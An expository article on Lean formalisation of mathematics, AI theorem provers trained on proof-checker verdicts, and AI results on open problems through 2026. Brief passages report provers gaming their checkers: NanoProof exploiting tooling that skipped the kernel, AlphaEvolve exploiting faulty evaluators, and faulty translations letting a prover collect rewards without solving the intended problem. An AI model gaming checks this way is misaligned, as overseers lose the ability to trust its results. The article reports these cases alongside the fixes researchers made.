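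The formalisation of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture was much faster. The conjecture concerns a set A of lists of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position without carrying. If adding pairs from A gives at most K times as many different lists as A contains, then A resembles a subgroup, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. More exactly, A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved this in November 2023, and volunteers finished formalising the proof in Lean about three weeks later.

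Tao posted lists of open tasks on the Lean users' chat forum, and people claimed them on a first-come, first-served basis. Bolan and colleagues report that keeping track of these claims took the organisers a lot of time. The group spent much of its effort in the first few days choosing suitable definitions for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof relies on. The project was fast partly because its proof needed little mathematics that Mathlib lacked, whereas the liquid project had to build a lot of theory first.

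### The Equational Theories Project

Those projects started from a finished proof. Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out whether volunteers could work in the same way on questions nobody had answered. The project concerns magmas, which are sets with any rule that combines two elements x and y into an element x ◇ y. A magma may satisfy laws, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times.

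The project asked, for every pair of these laws, whether the first implies the second. This makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. For example, the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z implies the law x ◇ y = z ◇ w, because it makes every product equal to x ◇ x. The commutative law does not imply the associative law. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the order doesn't matter, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 1/2 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1/4.

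More than fifty people took part, and they settled the last question on 14 April 2025. Of the possible implications, 8,178,279 are true, counting the 4,694 trivial ones from a law to itself, and 13,855,357 are false. Bolan and colleagues describe which methods worked, though the methods overlap:

| Method | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Trying every magma with two to four elements | 13,632,566 false implications, about 98% of the total |
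| Simple rewriting of one law by another | about 15,000 true implications, and about 4 million more that follow from them |
| Automated theorem provers | enough true implications to deduce all the others |
| Infinite magmas and larger finite ones | nearly all of the other 223,000 or so false implications |
| Constructions made for a single case | about two dozen false implications |

A magma with four elements is a 4 × 4 multiplication table, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, of them. A program can test which laws each table satisfies. If a table satisfies one law but not another, the first law does not imply the second. This search took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of the tables were enough to refute every implication that it could refute. With five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, too many to try.

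For the true implications, the volunteers used automated theorem provers, which are older programs that search for proofs by following fixed rules. A prover assumes that the first law holds and the second fails, then looks for a contradiction. Only 10,657 implications needed a direct proof. The others follow from these by chaining implications or by reversing the order of every product. Because provers can have bugs, the volunteers wrote scripts that turned the provers' output into Lean proofs.

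To refute implications that survived the small tables, the volunteers often tried operations of the form x ◇ y = ax + by. The law

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

does not imply x = x ◇ x, for instance. Take the remainders after division by 11 and let x ◇ y = x + 7y. Then (x ◇ y) ◇ x is 8x + 7y, and combining this with y gives 8x + 14y, which is the same as 8x + 3y. Combining y with that gives y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y, which leaves the remainder x. The first law therefore holds, but x ◇ x is 8x, so the other fails.

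Some false implications have no finite counterexample. For many of these, the volunteers used a greedy construction, which fills in an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time. They start with a few entries that break the unwanted law, and choose rules that guarantee the completed table satisfies the other law. They then prove that they can always fill in the next entry without breaking the rules. People can easily overlook a case in such an argument, and Bolan and colleagues report that Lean and the automated provers often revealed important gaps in what people had written.

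The most stubborn case was whether

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)

implies x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). It does not, but proving and formalising this took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. One related question is still open. The law x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) does not imply x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x in general, but nobody knows whether it does so for finite magmas. The volunteers briefly had "proofs" that it does, because they had given a prover a formula with a quantifier ("for all x") covering the wrong part. The prover had correctly proved something else, so statement fidelity was a problem even before anything reached Lean.

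Lean also did not check the complete answer as a single theorem. Separate proofs of all 22 million statements would have taken too long to compile, so the volunteers formalised 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones. Programs outside Lean derive the rest from these by simple steps, but a reader has to trust those programs as well.

In several respects the project was more like a laboratory experiment than a normal proof. The volunteers had no known proof to start from, so they could not plan the work with a blueprint. They applied a quick method to every question, then developed new methods for those still open, while a public dashboard showed how many remained. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers to the principal investigators of a large experiment, because the organisers spent most of their time managing tasks and reviewing code.

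The results also contain unexplained patterns. Every finite magma found to satisfy x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)) has n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n, but nobody has proved that this must be so. A small neural network trained on 1% of the implications predicted the others with 99.3% accuracy, which would still mean about 150,000 errors. Its accuracy may come partly from having learned how implications chain together.

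The order in which the volunteers tried methods affected what they learned. They developed a detailed theory of one law to refute some implications, and later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. They say they would not have developed the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

The project lasted seven months, much of it spent on a few hard cases. Computing probably took up little of that time, since the exhaustive search needed about a week on one processor core. ChatGPT guessed a useful set of rewriting rules for one law, and AI tools helped to write code for the web pages, but on most of the hard cases large language models offered nothing that people had not already thought of. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at writing Lean.

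### Fermat's Last Theorem and the cost of formalising with AI

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. A page on the Lean website describes a project to formalise the theorem, led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London. Buzzard's team works from a more modern version of the proof and has adopted the task system of the Equational Theories Project.

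In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude completed the formalisation first. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days, working largely autonomously, and quotes Buzzard's judgement that the result proves the theorem with "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that splits a theorem into small "missions" and records which statements depend on which, much as a blueprint does. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that helped to build the platform, reports in *Prove2Me* (2026) that earlier attempts without it failed because agents lost track of dependencies and repeated each other's work.

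The proof has about 13 million lines, which DAPLab (2026) puts at more than five times the size of Mathlib. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, according to SiliconANGLE, so the formal proof has about 100,000 lines for each page of the paper. Most of these lines presumably prove earlier results that Wiles could cite. According to Anthropic's technical report, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard's team therefore still has useful work to do. Other mathematicians can build on a library only if its definitions are general and they can find what they need in it, which matters much less for a proof of a single theorem.

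*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes AI agents that turned a graduate textbook of about 500 pages into roughly 130,000 lines of Lean within a week, proving all 340 target theorems and definitions. This cost around $100,000, or about $200 per page and $300 per target. *Beyond the Library* reports an average cost of only about $5 per problem using a $200 software subscription, but its system does not have to prove the older results that a paper cites. According to the figures in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), formalising and checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof added only about a fifth to the time spent finding it.

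These figures mostly leave out the time people need to check statements. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that formalised 20 optimisation papers, and people corrected its output by hand before releasing 110,910 lines. By July 2026, *EconCSLib* (2026) contained Lean formalisations of 24 papers from economics and computer science, four of them partial, totalling 986,391 lines. An AI system had judged that the formal statements matched the papers, but no one who can read Lean had finished confirming this, a step *EconCSLib* calls the expensive human part.

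## Training AI provers on a proof checker's verdicts

Besides checking finished proofs, Lean can help train the AI systems that write them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts it so that whatever earned a good score becomes more likely. This requires a scorer that can handle many attempts and is seldom wrong. For an informal proof, the scorer usually has to be an expert. In 2025 an OpenAI model wrote solutions in ordinary language to the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and former medallists graded them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). There aren't enough medallists to grade millions of attempts. Lean checks proofs automatically, and it accepts a false one only if its kernel has a bug.

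The verdict is this reliable only if it comes from the kernel. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover that used software to apply one tactic at a time. An early version accepted some steps without sending them to the kernel, and the prover found 12 invalid proofs that the software let through. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators in much the same way. Kripner and Straka changed the software to check each new piece of a proof, and they run every finished proof through Lean separately.

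### From statements to a better prover

Researchers call the basic training loop expert iteration. They gather mathematical statements and translate them into Lean, usually with another AI model. The prover searches for proofs, the kernel rejects the faulty ones, and a training program adjusts the prover to imitate the rest. The improved prover then tries the statements again and may prove some it missed.

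An untrained model would almost never produce a valid proof, so it needs human examples first. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof, a model with a billion adjustable numbers, on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, and then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They started the loop after this training, with 96,967 machine-translated statements.

Let s be a goal that the prover still has to prove, and let π(a | s) be the probability that it proposes the tactic a for that goal. The model also estimates d, the number of steps left on the longest branch of the proof, and gives the correct value a probability q(d | s). In simplified form, training changes the model's adjustable numbers to reduce

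L = −Σ [log π(a | s) + λ log q(d | s)],

where the sum covers every step of the accepted proofs, and λ is a small weight. Reducing L makes the tactics that worked more probable and the estimates of d more accurate.

Even a modest change in these probabilities matters for long proofs. If a proof has ten steps and the model gives each correct tactic a probability of 1/8, it will guess the whole proof about once in a billion tries. If training raises each probability to 1/4, it will guess the proof about once in a million tries.

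### Searching over proof steps

A prover can improve these odds further by testing steps as it goes, rather than guessing a whole proof at once. NanoProof's search closely follows that of Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. AlphaProof's search comes from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go.

The search builds a tree of goals. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but if this tactic leaves several new goals, the prover has to prove them all. The depth of the shortest proof of a goal s is therefore

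d(s) = 1 + min over tactics a of (max of d(s′) over the goals s′ that a leaves),

where the maximum counts as 0 if no goals are left. In the earlier Lean proof about sums of odd numbers, the induction tactic leaves two goals. One takes a single step ("rfl") and the other takes two ("rw" and "ring"), so the depth is 1 + 2 = 3. A finished proof earns a reward of −d, which favours short proofs and those that split a problem into separate parts.

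The program can't try every tactic to calculate d(s) exactly, so it uses the model's estimates. In each round it goes down the tree along tactics that look promising, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new goal, the model proposes a few tactics (six in NanoProof), and Lean runs them and discards any that fail. The program then updates the estimates for all the goals on that path. In one run, 18% of the valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path, and the program discarded those too.

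### AlphaProof and training during the contest

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's method in *Nature*. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of its Gemini model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, so the model presumably produced many versions of each problem.

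AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so a mistranslated problem can still be a useful exercise, even if the error made it false. According to DeepMind figures quoted by Kripner and Straka, the translation took 100,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, more than the 80,000 used for reinforcement learning.

AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. It generates millions of variants of a problem, tries to prove them, and learns from its successes until it can solve the original. Rute (2024), on a forum for Lean users, relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving the statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit. A variant may be provable when the original is still too hard, and learning from its proof can make AlphaProof more likely to try useful tactics.

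After people translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, contributing to a silver-medal score. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. According to Kripner and Straka, AlphaProof's extra training took 500 chip-days per problem, which would require about 170 chips to finish in three days.

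Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example all the pairs of numbers with some property. According to a passage from the Nature paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a public Gemini model used Python code to suggest hundreds of candidate answers. So even in 2024, AlphaProof relied on a general model for the answers it tried to prove in these problems.

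### General models with access to Lean

In 2025 the leading provers were mostly language models with special training in Lean. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection at school and undergraduate level, and that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% with up to 32 attempts per problem. PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from a university contest, was harder. Its January 2026 leaderboard lists 86 problems solved by Goedel-Prover-V2, 581 by Seed-Prover 1.5 and 668 by a system called Aleph, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). *Numina Fuse* (2026) states that solutions to all 672 had been reported for several systems by the end of September.

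By then, general models could do as well without a specialised prover. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave such models a fairly simple way to use Lean. After each edit to a Lean file, the model gets back Lean's error messages and a list of remaining goals. It can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks that the proof establishes the original statement and adds no assumptions. If the check fails, a model summarises what worked and what did not, and the next round starts from that summary. This continues until a proof passes or the money runs out.

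The table compares h1's results with those of provers trained for Lean. FATE-X contains algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams, and FC100-solved contains research conjectures whose solutions are known.

| Benchmark | Trained for Lean | DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | Strongest general model in h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (672 problems) | 581 (Seed-Prover 1.5) | 598 | 670 (GPT-5.5) |
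| FATE-X (100) | 34 (Leanstral 1.5) | 43 | 90 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FC100-solved (100) | 50 (AlphaProof) | 64 | 78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The systems in each row had unequal computing budgets, and the general models are mostly newer. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, matched AlphaProof's score on FC100-solved with a limit of about $0.30 per problem. Moalla and colleagues say the 670 problems GPT-5.5 solved are all the solvable ones in PutnamBench, which suggests that the version they used contained two faulty statements.

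The general models probably succeeded partly because far more mathematics exists in ordinary language than in Lean. DeepMind had said that the shortage of Lean examples limited training with formal proofs. A model that has learned to reason from informal mathematics can plan a proof in words and needs Lean mainly to express and check it. Kripner and Straka add that such a model can write Lean as ordinary text, whereas a search like AlphaProof's needs specially prepared data and software. The makers of general models may also have trained them on Lean's verdicts, so the models' success doesn't show that such training is useless.

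These models still depend heavily on the checker's feedback. Some successful attempts in h1 went through over a thousand rounds of summary and revision, and some took up to 95 hours. How a model is connected to Lean also matters. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier, simple loop but better in h1 with the same budget, because h1 let it use the tools more efficiently.

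### Why proving differs from Go

AlphaZero's success at Go does not show that a prover could improve without limit by practising against Lean, because a Go program can play against a copy of itself. As *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) explains, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner always faces a suitable challenge. Even a beginner wins about half its games against an equally weak copy.

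*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) points out that a prover faces a set of statements rather than an opponent, and that it has no obvious way to generate easier steps towards a statement that is too hard. If each search finds a proof with probability p, the prover needs an average of 1/p searches to get one example to learn from, which is two searches if p is 1/2 and 10,000 if p is 1/10,000. If p is nearly 1, proofs are plentiful but the prover has little left to learn from them.

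A failed search gives little information, because the statement may be false, or true but too hard to prove, or the search may have stopped just short of a proof. Most searches on open problems fail. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with Lean, settled 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, according to the news site The Decoder. With h1, Moalla and colleagues settled 8 of 236 statements listed as open. A prover that learned only from accepted proofs would have learned nothing from more than nine tenths of these problems.

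An accepted proof can also be worthless if the formal statement is wrong. In a collection of formalised conjectures, h1 quickly disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, because that version lacked a hypothesis. Finding such mistakes is useful in a public collection, but in training they can let a prover earn rewards without solving the intended problem. For example, if a faulty translation requires a number to be both greater than 1 and less than 0, the prover can earn its reward just by pointing out the contradiction.

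The kernel also accepts clumsy proofs as well as clear ones. NanoProof once proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) in 30 steps, of which only 3 were needed. Kripner and Straka use a program that deletes steps and checks whether the proof still works, and they train NanoProof only on the shortened versions. In one run, the program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

A short proof can still be hard to read. The forum discussion of the AlphaProof paper reproduces AlphaProof's proof of a 2018 Putnam problem, which is a dense block of code without comments. A reader who tried to run it in November 2025 got an error because one of Lean's tactics had changed, although the proof presumably still works in the version of Lean it was written for. In early 2026, the AI systems GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. According to *What Remains Human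 in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a person named Sothanaphan then translated it into a conventional argument.

### Finding statements of the right difficulty

One remedy is a curriculum, which favours statements that are neither too easy nor too hard for the prover. NanoProof, like AlphaProof, tries each statement several times at first, then less often picks statements that it keeps proving or has never proved. It also avoids statements it has proved in one step, which would include some of the self-contradictory translations. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* found that, with the same amount of computing, expert iteration did far better than search without learning. If the statements varied enough in difficulty, the prover gradually learned to prove harder ones without human proofs of them.

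Training on a checker's verdicts requires enough suitable statements to prove, so some researchers have trained a second model, a conjecturer, to invent them. In a system called STP, the conjecturer learns to produce statements that the current prover can only just prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, studied when such a prover and conjecturer can keep improving. They represent theorems as points and link two if every prover of a given type is about equally likely to prove either. The conjecturer starts from known theorems and follows these links to new ones.

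Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The main assumption is that, for every finite set of theorems, links to theorems outside the set make up a large enough share of all its members' links. In a chain of theorems, 1,000 neighbouring ones would have just two links leading out, and progress would be slow. In a branching tree with three links at each theorem, 1,000 connected ones would have 1,002. It is unclear whether real mathematics is more like the chain or the tree.

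The new theorems may also be dull. Chen and Li give the example of ever more complicated arithmetic problems, which could increase the number of known theorems without limit. STP needed a filter to remove artificially complicated conjectures, and the conjectures in a similar system, Minimo, tended to become longer instead of deeper. Chen and Li propose choosing conjectures that lead to as many new theorems as possible within a few links. This should spread the training more widely, but a theorem can differ from the others and still be uninteresting. STP had solved only 8 PutnamBench problems on the January 2026 leaderboard, though that score depends on the underlying model as well as the generated conjectures.

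Another remedy is to break a hard theorem into lemmas. Goedel-Architect creates a blueprint, like those used in large formalisations, and has separate agents prove its lemmas. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash and starting from informal proofs, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems in up to four attempts each, at about $1.47 per problem. In h1, which has no fixed plan, the same model solved 598 in one attempt each, at about $1.08 per problem. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam contest, another system, Numina, used a special procedure with helper agents and a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 solved the same problem in h1 for $81.52. A model in h1 can still divide a proof into lemmas, so these results are evidence only against imposing the division from outside.

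### Whether the feedback can run out

Lean can keep checking proofs for as long as someone pays for the computing, but useful verdicts are harder to get. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computing as NanoProof, which works in much the same way. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each, but it isn't strong enough for olympiad problems.

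Extra computing also brings diminishing returns on a fixed set of problems. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1, raising the limit from $25 to $150 per problem increased the number of FC100-solved problems proved from 66 to 73. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66 with a limit below $9, so a larger budget could not easily make up for a weaker model. Training a still better prover on Lean's verdicts would require new statements that current provers can prove only some of the time. A conjecturer can produce as many of these as the computing allows, but people have so far had to pick out any worth learning.

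## AI results from olympiad problems to open problems, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad was a convenient early test for AI because its problems are carefully chosen and the examiners know the solutions in advance. It has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of them, scoring 28 of 42, one point short of a gold medal. In July 2025 a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42, which is gold-medal level, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Google DeepMind reported the same score.

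Contest problems need ingenuity but little theory. FrontierMath, a collection of problems from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on more advanced mathematics, and a program can mark the answers. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But a perfect solver could still have scored nearly 60% with that many errors, so they can't explain a score of 5%. A more serious problem is that a model can reach the right answer without a proof.

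### First attempts at open problems

Open problems have no answer key, and it isn't always clear that they are still open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful as a literature search but produced no new mathematics.

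Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, records that someone resolved Erdős problem 707 that same month by prompting an AI to write a Lean proof. In December the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. Peer review was still pending, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

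First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoided some of this confusion. Specialists contributed ten problems they had already solved, at least two of which had been open for years. OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model and published its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, it believed that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. It had also thought its solution to problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

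OpenAI admits that this was not a properly controlled test. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented on them, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training. James Lee, one of the researchers, says it could solve two of the problems at the start and at least three more as training went on, by OpenAI's own estimate.

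On 20 May 2026, an OpenAI model became the first language model to resolve a somewhat famous open problem, according to Understanding AI. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. Larger grids with a well-chosen spacing do slightly better than any fixed multiple of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model disproved this conjecture during an evaluation by OpenAI.

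Other researchers have built on the disproof, which is better evidence of its value than the problem's fame. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed. In one, Bloom and three colleagues show that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The conjecture is that for any finite set of numbers, either the sums of all pairs or their products take nearly as many different values as possible.

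### The August 2026 results

The same announcement, from around 1 August, presents ten results by an internal version of Astra. One settles how large a convex shape (one with no dents or holes) can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it whose coordinates are all whole numbers. The result gives the largest possible volume in every dimension. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5. The triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has this area, and its centre of mass is at (0, 0).

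The model also settled Erdős problem 183, which can be described using a party where every two guests are linked by a coloured thread. With two colours, six guests are enough to guarantee three who are all linked to each other by threads of the same colour, and with three colours 17 are needed. The model proved that the number of guests needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. OpenAI's staff wrote up the ten arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised each of them in Lean.

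It is unclear how much these results cost. OpenAI's announcement says that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which seems to be a total, or about $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in a blog post, understands OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, which could mean nearly $20,000 altogether. His figure may come from the accompanying paper, since he also quotes a phrase about the problems that doesn't appear in the announcement. Neither the announcement nor the post gives a breakdown by problem. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution, which may matter more than the tenfold difference.

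Also in August, Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Platt and Trudgian had checked that the first 12 trillion non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, but mathematicians also study what share of all the non-trivial zeros must lie there. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a research version of Claude raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and wrote 31 million tokens in total.

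According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the argument, and another employee worked with Claude to formalise it in Lean. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not lower the percentage. Anthropic said it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

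Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, later proved the same bound from papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude. If so, the proof was missing because nobody had thought of combining them, not because it needed a new concept.

### The October 2026 releases

The number of claims then rose sharply. In late September OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged AI companies to publish such results promptly, along with the model, prompts and computing they used, according to Business Standard.

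On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The effort on the Navier–Stokes equations a month earlier had used thousands of agents.

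Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised more. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all the Lean proofs provided and checking that they were internally consistent, but does not claim to understand them. That check did not cover manuscripts without a formal proof, and it did not establish whether each formal statement matches its paper. OpenAI published a procedure for revising the papers, so it evidently expected some corrections.

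The release included progress on three of the five unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, among them the Hodge conjecture. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis impressed number theorists most. All the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1, but nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The proof, in a paper of the same name cited in *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026), excludes all zeros with real part above 7/8.

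The largest real part of the zeta function's zeros limits the error in estimates of how many primes there are up to x. If that real part is at most 7/8, the error is at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full Riemann hypothesis. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times.

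OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can solve certain problems. Another was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In ordinary space, Kakeya sets need only contain segments of length 1 instead of whole lines. They can have zero volume, but under the conjecture they must still have the full dimension of the space around them. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions. The general case matters because stronger conjectures about waves, such as the local smoothing conjecture, would be false if it were false. OpenAI released the model's output for both results so that experts could study it.

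The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. The Millennium problem is to construct the theory rigorously and prove that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, which is only half of the problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Because outsiders cannot examine the proof, the claim should count for very little, especially compared with results that come with a Lean proof.

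### How Alpöge and Claude approached the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. It stated that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He linked to a Lean proof but supplied no conventional paper. Mowshowitz quotes much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The project's timeline starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI's release that day and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis.

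The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 about the analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. For elliptic curves, the analogue is that the number of points modulo p differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. For y² = x³ − x modulo 5, the difference is 2 and the limit is about 4.5.

Stepanov bounded the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers don't have a useful derivative, so this method does not carry over directly to the primes.

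Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led to a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link acts as one extra repetition of a zero. He says Claude then suggested the length of the chain, which needs about √X links to count primes up to X.

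The argument ends in a conflict between size and divisibility. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024, so it cannot be below 1,000. Similarly, if the count of primes strayed too far from its estimate, the functions in the chain would be too small to be as divisible as they are. The effect of any error in the count grows in proportion to the chain's length, but the losses in the argument grow with the square of the length. Balancing the two at about √X links gives the exponent 1/2 that the hypothesis requires.

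According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The division of labour is known only from his account, which suggests that an expert's choice of direction mattered early on, even though Claude supplied most of the mathematics at the end.

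### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. (Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he called this a joke on 23 November, but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still repeated the figure as fact in December.)

Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers had run it through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, a useful safeguard after Trail of Bits demonstrated a bug in Lean two months earlier. The volunteers also worked from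 an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof separately. He compiled all the files and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker con-leche accepted it in about three minutes, and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, reached a computing limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit.

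A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended theorem is less of a worry here than in most AI proofs, because the theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which is short enough for specialists to examine closely. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* also reports that people have since confirmed some of the theorem's concrete consequences for primes by computer.

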